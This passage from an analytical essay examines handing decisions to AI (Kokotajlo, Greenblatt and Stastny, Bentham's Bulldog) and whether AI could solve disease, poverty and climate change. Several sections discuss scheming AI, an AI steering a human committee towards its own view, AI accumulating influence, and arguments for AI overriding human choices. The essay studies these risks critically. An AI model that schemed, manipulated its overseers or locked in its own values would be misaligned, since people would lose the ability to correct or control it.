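The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had made the task look too hard. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) suggested choosing some admirable people who have died, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. That instruction is easy to write, but the AI would still have to work out what those people would have thought of situations they never imagined, so this too is indirect normativity. It would also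 preserve their prejudices.

### Philosophy that can wait

In drawing a practical conclusion for philosophers and mathematicians, Bostrom repeated a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have accomplished something important but didn't. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Häggström (2014) expected the passage to anger many of his fellow mathematicians.

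Bostrom argues that a discovery's value lies in having the answer sooner. If a philosopher explains free will in 2035 and an AI would have explained it in 2045, the philosopher has given the world ten extra years of understanding it, which may not change much. He therefore suggests leaving some of the eternal questions to "our hopefully more competent successors", while people work to ensure that there will be such successors.

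His point about mathematics looks stronger now than it did in 2014, since AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It is less persuasive as career advice, because a gifted number theorist might be a mediocre AI safety researcher. Some philosophical questions also can't be postponed. Anyone who set up CEV would have to decide at the start whose wishes to include, and whether animals or people not yet born should count. The AI could give an opinion on these questions only after someone had decided how it should form its opinions.

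### Trusting AI and letting it decide

The debate in 2026 is more about which decisions people should let AI make, and when, than about what a superintelligence should value. That March, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts about AI, separated two steps in *Types of Handoff to AIs*.

A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a program makes a small handoff of this kind, relying on Claude not to insert a security flaw that the programmer would never notice.

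In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, set in 2028, an American superintelligence negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could reject the treaty but doesn't object. Whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the committee was wrong, and its members came to agree. Kokotajlo compares this arrangement to a kingdom where a child king's word is law but his vizier runs things, so anyone who wants to know whether there will be a war should study the vizier.

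Trusting an AI is different from letting it make decisions, because a trustworthy AI may still be the wrong one to put in charge. A charity's board might hire a chief executive who never lies and would leave as soon as the board asked, but it could still regret the appointment if that person enjoyed taking risks that its members hated. Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AI too early, while it might still be scheming, and to hand over decisions too late. People would then keep slowing down an AI that they had already given the power to ruin them.

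In the discussion below the post, one critic called the terms slippery. Kokotajlo hopes that people might avoid a trust handoff by having AI systems monitor one another, yet he also describes a network of such systems as one form of trust handoff. A company's employees could wreck it if they all agreed to, but nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed trust to them. Unless it is clear what counts as a handoff, a forecast that it will happen by 2028 can't turn out false. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how far one AI dominates. Someone replying from Kokotajlo's side liked the comparison with employees and admitted some dissatisfaction with the wording, but denied that the concepts were empty.

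The critic is right that the terms are poor for pinpointing when an event happens, but they are still useful for questioning a plan. A company that promises to keep "a human in the loop" has made a promise about decisions, not trust. Even that promise may mean little. Another commenter gives the example of a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings.

### What an AI would need before people deferred to it

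Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny examine a nearly complete decision handoff in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), written for a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Deference in their sense goes well beyond handing over technical alignment work. The AI systems would do almost everything needed to get through the arrival of superintelligence:

- align the next generation of AI
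- deal with dangers from outside, such as a reckless rival or a terrorist with a biological weapon
- gain time, for instance by negotiating with competitors
- decide which of these matters most, and when it is safe to make AI more capable

People would still decide the long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth. The AI would remain corrigible, meaning it would obey a chosen group of people, be honest with them, and let them correct it or shut it down. Greenblatt and Stastny think this is substantially better than building an AI that pursues CEV directly, because it leaves people's options open.

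The work would require good judgement on questions where feedback is poor, including philosophical ones. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that an AI as good as the top human experts would be good enough. They say they could accept the judgement of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, four people in AI safety who disagree a great deal. They think poorer judgement within that range might make the work take five times as long, but needn't ruin it. That seems generous, because Soares leads MIRI, which wants a halt to work on AI that could become smarter than people, and Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, which does that work. If one of them is badly wrong about whether to do that work, the harm could be much greater than a delay.

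The first AI wouldn't have to be perfect, because it could improve its successors. Greenblatt and Stastny call the starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a marble rolls towards the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. An invented example shows why the starting point matters. An AI with 100 faults of judgement designs a successor, removing 60 faults and adding 30, which leaves 70. If faults keep falling by the same proportion, about 17 are left after five generations. If an AI with slightly worse judgement removed 30 and added 60, its fifth-generation descendant would have about 371, though each AI in that line would probably believe it was making progress.

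Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over rivals, they tentatively put the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at ">90%?". Their essay mostly assumes that the first AI systems aren't scheming, so this isn't their estimate for the whole undertaking. If there were an 80% chance that the AI wasn't scheming and a 50% chance that its judgement was good enough, the 90% would fall to 36% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9).

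They warn that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time. A company would have to test an AI's judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check, and doing that in a few months would probably be "a huge mess". If the company couldn't get more time, they think its best option would probably still be to defer, but to AI that is barely capable enough for the work, because weaker AI is easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. On the present course, they expect somewhat more of the danger to come from AI that isn't wise, competent or aligned enough than from scheming.

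An AI with good judgement might tell the company that built it that its leaders had been reckless, which would give them a reason to train that honesty out of it. They might also ignore its advice to slow down, and better advice wouldn't help if they cared more about building superintelligence themselves than about safety. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building it themselves, with a 30% risk that it took over, than a 20% chance of building it safely.

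### Handing over to an AI that can change its mind

Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep deciding questions of value. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should take over most of those as well. The piece is a personal guest post for Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI.

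The essay argues that almost every past society did something monstrous that most of its members accepted, and that it would be suspicious if the present one were the first exception. An AI could be more virtuous than people, because its makers can aim for virtue in a way that evolution didn't. It could also think better and much faster. The essay therefore argues that an AI should keep examining its moral views and revise them when it finds a good argument, because an AI with fixed values would preserve the mistakes of the people who chose them.

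Population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be, shows how much could depend on such arguments. One world might have 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each, and another 100 people with a welfare of 12 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger world is better, by 2,000 to 1,200. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level, say 5. The smaller world then has a value of 100 × (12 − 5) = 700 and the larger one 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000, which is worse than if nobody existed.

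Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by the right theory, and that an unguided future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On this view, if there is no right theory, the AI should seek the compromise, perhaps by giving each theory a share of seats in an imaginary parliament based on how many people would accept it after reflection.

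These guesses support caution as much as they support handing decisions to AI. If the total view were wrong, an AI that sincerely adopted it might fill space with lives that should never have existed, and would do this much more thoroughly than muddled humans. Bentham's Bulldog sets strict conditions for handing over most of the important decisions. People should first have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and should have seen it do well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. The AI should also have stable preferences, be far more intelligent than people, be good at philosophy, and be reluctant to make its current values permanent. Until then, people should consult AI but decide for themselves.

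A version of the idea already guides a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude. In its description of how it wants Claude to behave, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, Anthropic says that Claude should ideally follow the true, universal ethics if one exists. If not, Claude should follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow towards, and failing that, the document's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care. So Anthropic has left open what the right values are, much as Yudkowsky did, though for now it also gives Claude many ordinary instructions.

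### Could people get the decisions back?

A handover to AI could be temporary. People might put AI in charge only during an emergency, such as a race that the competing companies can't stop. AI systems might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, and they could return control to people once the danger had passed. Greenblatt and Stastny also propose a temporary handover, in which the AI gathers influence and resources "to hand back to the humans".

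A well-meaning AI might leave these questions to people. Its makers might have aligned it well enough to manage a crisis but not to redesign civilisation, and a wise AI would know the difference. It could take only modest, cautious steps, postpone the largest choices, and ask living people what they value instead of predicting it from models of their brains. People would also find it easier to accept a decision they had reached themselves.

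The Roman republic appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for up to six months, and for centuries most of them gave the power back. Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life. Handing power to an AI would add a problem that Rome didn't have, because people might forget how to govern in the meantime. Parliaments could still review the AI's proposals, but choosing between finished plans would give them little practice at making their own. The loss of skill would be hard to see as long as the AI did well. People who wanted to take the decisions back would have to keep making some difficult ones themselves from beginning to end, which would soon look like a waste of money if an AI could do it better and faster.

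### Believing without understanding

An AI might give people true moral beliefs that they don't understand. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A reliable friend tells her it is wrong, and she believes the friend without thinking further. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Hills holds that moral understanding includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Eleanor couldn't tell whether the same reasons apply to oysters. If she gives up meat, she won't be responding to whatever makes eating it wrong.

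Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. People readily trust a stranger's directions to the station. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, believing those people should be just as sensible. Part of the answer, which McGrath has also explored, may be that people have no independent way to check a moral expert, human or AI.

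Defenders of moral deference can reply that understanding isn't all that matters. If eating meat is wrong because of what it does to animals, the animals are better off when Eleanor stops, whatever her reasons. An AI could also explain itself and answer questions for as long as she liked, which most friends wouldn't do. *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) tries to keep the benefits of both reasoning for oneself and deferring to AI. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. The paper recommends "epistemic heed", which means using one's own reason as much as possible while heeding what a superintelligence says whenever possible.

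This is sensible advice for Eleanor, who could learn the arguments in an afternoon. It helps less when people have tried their best to understand the AI's reasoning and still can't, because they then have to choose which half of the advice to follow. An explanation could also make people feel they understand something when they don't. ChatGPT's moral arguments, after all, influenced people in both directions. The objection is strongest where the point is to work out how to live, and much weaker in an emergency, when few people would refuse a good evacuation order because they didn't understand it.

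### A subject without an agreed test

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, has warned for years that AI may be worse at philosophy than people realise, in LessWrong essays such as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Philosophers have no agreed test for whether they have solved a problem, and nobody can say exactly what makes philosophical reasoning good. A developer can train an AI to program by running the code it writes, but has no similar check for ethics. AI could therefore become superhuman at engineering and persuasion while remaining mediocre at philosophy. People might not notice, because fluent but mediocre philosophy is hard to tell from good philosophy. Meanwhile, the engineering would raise new philosophical questions, such as whether a thousand copies of one mind should have a thousand votes.

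Greenblatt and Stastny share part of this concern. They expect companies to neglect judgement in fields with poor feedback, because customers mostly pay for work whose quality they can soon see. But they also point out that researchers can test an AI in a way they can't test a human thinker. They could give it only the information that people had at some earlier time, have it reason in several different ways, and see which way best predicted what happened next. The researchers would then have to hope that the ways of reasoning that work for forecasting also work for ethics, where no later event can show which answer was right.

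Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best of them, and building tests of philosophical skill. These checks would probably expose a bad philosopher, but they would be less good at certifying a great one, since philosophers disagree about the answers and training could teach the AI to impress them. Once people had some assurance of the AI's ability, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. This is circular in the same way as I. J. Good's case, but harder to escape, because in Good's case a machine that gave bad advice on how to control it might at least be caught misbehaving.

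Human philosophers have no agreed test either, so Dai's worry doesn't show that people should do all the philosophy. It is a good reason not to act quickly on the results, since a mistaken book on ethics does little damage while people are free to dispute it for a century.

### An early answer that becomes permanent

An AI with great power could end that freedom by putting its first answer into practice everywhere. Greenblatt and Stastny say that hasty commitments and bad advice about the long-run use of resources could be catastrophic even without an AI takeover. Yudkowsky tried to guard against this by having his AI change any rule that people would predictably come to hate, before they came to hate it. But this protects people only if the AI predicts their regret correctly.

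Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people carries the same risk, since people have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. The handover could include a legal procedure for reversing it, and developers could train AI to be wary of making its values permanent. Human intentions can be just as bad as an AI's, but a superintelligence would be better able to keep its values in place. Tyrants die, their heirs quarrel, and their officials stop obeying, whereas a superintelligence could copy its values exactly into every successor and would not need to rely on officials. A legal procedure for taking back power would work only as long as the AI respected it, so people should want to see it used successfully on something important while they can still enforce it.

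### The claim to decide for oneself

All these objections would be much weaker if the AI were proved wise, but people might still object to being ruled by it. Most people think a patient may refuse a treatment even when the doctor knows far better whether it would work. Yudkowsky accepts a similar rule between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing what others really want and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He doesn't extend the rule to a superintelligence. If a genie explained why Fred's wish would kill him and then granted it because Fred insisted, Yudkowsky would see little difference between that and shooting Fred.

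Bentham's Bulldog questions how much weight the claim deserves, since people already let representatives decide for them and nobody asks the public to vote on which cancer treatments to develop. If most future minds are digital, keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than it protected. Giving humans a veto over a wiser AI would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and do as they please there, while AI puts the rest of the universe to the best use.

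The comparison with Carlsen assumes part of what is in dispute. The rules of chess define winning, so a beginner who overrules him is making a mistake. People who overrule an AI about how to live might also be making a mistake, or they might have different goals. Representatives are a weaker precedent than they seem, because voters can remove them. The argument about digital minds would be powerful if such minds existed, were conscious, and had no other protection, but people could give them rights without giving AI systems the final say over everything.

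However, a patient's right to refuse treatment covers only their own body and doesn't include a right to infect other patients. Choices about how to spend a life or run a town seem more like refusing treatment. Choices about whether to release a dangerous AI or a new virus put other people at risk, and a government that ignored much better advice on them in the name of self-rule should have to explain why to the people it harmed.

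## Would answers from AI be enough to solve climate change, disease and poverty?

Good advice can go unused for decades. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The British navy did not order lemon juice for its fleet until 1795. Lind was partly to blame for the delay because he didn't see how much his result mattered, but the navy also had to believe it, buy the fruit and load it onto ships. If an AI finds a cure for a disease, people will still have to trust it, pay for it and distribute it.

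### What limits the returns to intelligence

An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies this piece of economics to intelligence. He asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and lists five things that can hold the task up however smart the AI is:

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
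- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer physicist would still need a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error about where they started can soon ruin a forecast.
- Laws, habits and governments are hard to change. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
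- No amount of intelligence gets round the laws of physics, such as the speed of light.

A simple calculation shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which six go on thinking and four on waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks. The project still takes just over four years, so it runs about two and a half times as fast, not a hundred. If thinking makes up a share *f* of the work and AI speeds it up *s* times, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

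1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2.5 in this example. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for biological processes such as growth, so the proofs AI produced in 2026 are a poor guide to how fast it could cure diseases.

Amodei also expects AI to shorten the wait for experiments and clinical trials. It might learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help to reform the trials. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still concedes too much, because nobody can rule out that a far smarter AI would get round most of these obstacles. That is true, but anyone planning for the next ten years needs some reason to think it would do so in time.

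### Decades of medicine in a few years

Amodei forecasts that AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten. He bases this on an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them don't depend on one another, so AI biologists could run hundreds of projects at once, though each may still need four years of waiting. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work first time.

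He also argues that clinical trials need not take up all the time saved, because they are slow largely when drugs barely work, as most new ones do. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. If a drug raises this to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it raises recovery to 80%, they need fewer than 40 in each group. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

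This is a good argument about whether a drug works, but a weaker one about whether it is safe. An effective drug can still have rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, doctors would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Amodei recognises that a drug against ageing might need decades of observation. The COVID vaccines also had emergency funding, and the pandemic quickly produced enough infections to compare the trial groups. Still, medicine is probably the strongest case for his view, because a patient can benefit from an effective pill without having to reorganise anything else.

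### From an invention to its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" although both were transformative. They distinguish inventing a better AI method from building a useful product, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use it. A breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the delays in product development and adoption.

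Learning to use a new technology well can take decades. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they did much for productivity. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric one saved little. The large gains came when owners laid out their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. They had to discover all of this by trial and error.

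More recently, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless to a doctor who wants a warning before starting treatment. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever errors have serious consequences.

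Evidence from 2025 and 2026 offers some support for each side. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI had reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks surveys in which 62% of people used generative AI by May 2026. But only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

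Firms have moved more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business. More than half of those used it in three parts or fewer, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. The gains are real where firms can measure the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts them at 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, with smaller gains on tasks that need deeper reasoning. The March 2026 update of economist Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports the first signs of such gains in figures for the whole economy. People have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity, but most have not yet reorganized much around it.

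A more capable AI might spread differently from earlier technologies such as the generator, which couldn't redesign the factories it powered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that a highly capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like older inventions. Both points are fair, and they are the best reason to doubt that a forty-year lag will happen again.

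However, some obstacles involve authority rather than knowledge. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that AI agents working inside an organisation will still have to find out who holds the relevant knowledge, who may overrule whom, and who can sign off on a decision. Agents that finish their tasks faster may make these questions more pressing. An AI could take just an afternoon to plan the merger of two hospitals, but it can't give itself permission to close one of them. People could grant it that power, but this would be the decision handoff that Kokotajlo describes, with all its risks.

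### Why poverty is harder than disease

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies are complex and full of human constraints, including corruption. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health workers could give a one-dose malaria vaccine much more easily than they can treat each bout of illness, and releasing altered mosquitoes might mean they don't have to reach every patient.

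Amodei's "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2,000 per person each year. Ten years of such growth would bring that to about $12,400, roughly China's present level, if the population stayed the same. At 10%, the rate that several East Asian countries sustained in the late twentieth century, it would reach about $5,200. So even if AI matched human planners' best record, incomes would rise by well under half as much as in the dream scenario. He says that none of this will happen by default.

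The organisations that might use AI to help poor people are also short of the means to do so. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports interviews in which staff at such organisations described many experiments with AI but little lasting use. The organisations struggled to hire engineers, made decisions far more slowly than the technology changed, and remembered earlier technologies that had failed them. Better models might reduce the need for engineers, but they would do less to speed up decisions at an aid agency whose board has good reasons to be careful when people's lives are at stake.

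### Fixes, wicked problems and solutionism

The argument over whether an invention can solve a social problem is about as old as Good's hopes for his machine. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued that changing how millions of people behave is slow and uncertain, so it is often easier to turn the problem into one an engineer can solve. He called this a technological fix. If a region is short of water, for example, officials can try to persuade everyone to use less, or they can build a plant that takes the salt out of seawater. Weinberg also liked the intrauterine contraceptive device because a woman had to decide to use it only once, not every day. Amodei's one-dose vaccine follows the same logic.

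Weinberg thought technological fixes would give reformers more time and options, not replace social reform altogether. He went too far with some examples, such as the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with making leaders afraid to start a large war. A fix leaves the original problem in place if it has to work every time and kills millions if it fails once.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning at Berkeley, explained why many public problems can't be solved like an equation or a chess puzzle. They called problems of the second kind "tame" and the public ones "wicked". Nobody can state a wicked problem fully without already favouring some solution. If poverty means low income, its cause might be a weak economy, poor schools or bad health, and each would need a different remedy. A wicked problem also has no point at which the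 work is finished, and its solutions are better or worse instead of true or false. Every serious attempt changes the situation permanently. For example, a city can't build a motorway as a trial and then put the old neighbourhoods back.

An AI asked to "solve poverty" would first have to choose what counts as poverty, and people would disagree with its choice. But Rittel and Webber stretched the category of wicked problems to cover nearly all public policy, and treated each one as essentially unique. Governments have learned a good deal from one another about how to stop children dying of diarrhoea, regardless of how they define poverty, which would be impossible if every policy problem were strictly unique.

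In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, attacked solutionism, his name for the habit of treating every difficulty as a tame problem. One of his examples was BinCam, a dustbin with a phone in its lid that photographed each piece of rubbish and posted the picture to Facebook, so that households would compete to recycle more. The device was based on the assumption that people recycle too little because nobody is watching them. It did not address whether they ought to recycle for better reasons, or whether shops should sell less packaging. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) find a larger version of this hope among writers on artificial general intelligence, who imagine that it will dissolve messy human institutions and leave pure progress behind.

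Morozov's warning is most useful when someone is about to define a problem badly, but people can also use it as an excuse to refuse partial help. Mosquito nets don't address the causes of poverty, but children who sleep under them are less likely to die of malaria, and families can use them before anyone has a better theory of development.

A technical answer largely solved smallpox. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, so the world had the essential answer for 181 years before the disease was gone. Two later inventions made the final campaign much easier. Freeze-dried vaccine survived hot journeys without refrigeration, and a simple forked needle let people with little training give it. The disease also suited the campaign because its victims were easy to recognise and it had no animal hosts. The campaign still needed organisation, but technology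 reduced the amount to what health workers could manage. Reducing the organisation that a solution needs is the most promising way for AI to help with the problems that Rittel and Webber would have called wicked.

### Betting on AI to solve climate change

In 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt whether the world could meet its climate goals as well as AI's demand for energy. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* quotes him as saying that people would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and reports that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also ruled out meeting the goals through conservation. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of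 the AI industry, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, though not to reject it.

His own explanation for the failure weakens his argument. If countries miss their targets because they can't organise themselves, they will have the same trouble carrying out a brilliant plan from an AI. His bet makes sense only if AI finds something that needs much less organising, such as a source of clean power so cheap that companies would buy it without any climate policy.

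In his 2026 essay *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines that people finish a superintelligence in 2035 after spending $15 trillion. They ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop burning fossil fuels, which they already knew they should do, and adds that they have made the job harder by waiting and by burning more fuel to build the superintelligence. Friedman concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower, not information, and recommends a carbon tax and a modern electricity grid.

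Friedman is right about much of the task, since countries can already build wind farms and power lines. But people need less willpower to cut emissions when doing so is cheaper. Amodei expects AI-assisted research to make cuts so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections weaken. That is plausible for steel, cement and aviation, where clean methods are still expensive. Friedman also asks too little of his oracle by having it invent nothing.

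In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, grants that technology may be remarkable in a century but distrusts the assumption that a breakthrough will come just when people need one. He describes a way of reasoning backwards that suits investors: powerful AI is coming and will need enormous amounts of energy, so a breakthrough in fusion must be on its way too. An investor can bet on ten such breakthroughs and grow rich if one succeeds, but a government that plans its energy supply around a single breakthrough hasn't spread its risk in this way. Karpf's objection is a good reason to ask for evidence about when breakthroughs will come, though it doesn't show that the technology will fail.

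The available figures are for AI that gives more modest help. In its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expects data centres' electricity use to double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3% of world demand. The energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But an agent's task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text question, and people are giving agents more to do.

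AI could probably save more energy than it uses, contrary to a common complaint. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equal to 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030.

The savings may not happen, because they depend on energy companies overcoming a shortage of digital skills, scattered data and old equipment. The same report estimates that if AI makes economies grow faster, the growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving. The IEA wrote in an earlier analysis that AI can help to cut emissions but is "not a silver bullet". None of these figures includes a discovery on the scale that Schmidt needs, and nobody knows how to predict when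 one would happen.

AI companies are running into the limits Amodei describes in their own work. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes "real-world speed bumps" in the supply of energy equipment and technology. The memory that AI chips need is in short supply, grid connections are slow, and some communities don't want a data centre nearby. If the world's richest companies can't quickly get power to their own buildings, an AI's plan to rebuild the entire energy system will also be slow to carry out.

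### Promised technologies and delay

Thirty years of climate policy provide evidence of what people do when they expect a better technology later. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson divide that history into five periods, each with its own way of stating the climate goal and its own hopes for technology.

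| Period | How governments stated the goal | Technologies they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Capturing carbon at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of gases in the air | Carbon capture, then burning plants for energy and burying the carbon |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Keep within a total budget of carbon | Removing carbon from the air later |
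| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More removal, including by machines |

Carbon capture shows how the promise of a future technology could do harm before the technology arrives. Its supporters expected it to cut a power station's emissions by up to 90%. Companies built new fossil-fuel plants that were "ready" for the equipment, but most never had it installed.

The models governments use to plan climate policy made this easier. They calculate the cheapest route to a target and discount future costs, counting them as smaller the later they fall. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in forty years counts as about $28 today. A model will therefore select that over a $50 cut this year, even if nobody has yet built the removal machines at scale. Removal was first included to save money, but each time governments fell behind, the models had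 to include more of it to keep the target within reach, and the plan came to depend on it.

McLaren and Markusson don't accuse anyone of planning the delay. They think many scientists made the promises in good faith and that the delay may have become visible only afterwards. Their history can't show what governments would have done without the promises, and politicians who disliked costly measures might have found another excuse. It also barely covers solar power, where the promise came true. The price of solar panels fell by about nine tenths during the 2010s. That success hardly supports waiting, because much of the fall came from what manufacturers learned while filling orders from countries that bought panels when they were still expensive.

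Experiments have given mixed results on whether hearing about a technical remedy for climate change makes individuals less committed to cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their more than 650 participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then did more to cut emissions than the rest, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had 984 Americans read about ways to remove carbon from the air. Some of the descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, which weakened support for cutting emissions. The effect may depend on whether a remedy alarms or reassures people. Builders usually present AI's help with the climate as reassuring, but neither experiment tested the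 effect of hearing about AI, and governments planning energy policy may not react as individuals do.

### When waiting pays

Waiting for a better tool is sometimes sensible. Suppose a task would cost 10 now or 1 later with AI, and failing to do it in time would cost 100. If waiting adds a probability *p* of failure, its expected cost is 1 + 100*p*, so waiting is cheaper than acting now only if *p* is below 9%.

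| Choice | Cost of the work | Added chance of failure | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it now | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Wait | 1 | 5% | 6 |
| Wait | 1 | 9% | 10 |
| Wait | 1 | 15% | 16 |
| Spend 2 on preparation, then wait | 3 | 3% | 6 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the saving is greater than the added chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure. With the same saving and a failure that costs 1,000, the highest added chance of failure that would justify waiting falls from 9% to 0.9%. As the last row shows, there is usually an option between doing everything and doing nothing. If waiting unprepared would add a 15% risk, a little preparation that cuts it to 3% is worth far more than it costs. For climate change, the preparation might be building power lines that any future source of clean energy would need.

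The example leaves out the harm that a problem does while people wait. If the problem costs 2 a year, five years of waiting add 10 to the total cost, which makes waiting the worse choice even if AI is certain to arrive. A malaria cure in ten years would do nothing for the children who die before then. Climate change also does lasting harm during the wait, since much of the carbon dioxide that people emit in that time will stay in the air for centuries.

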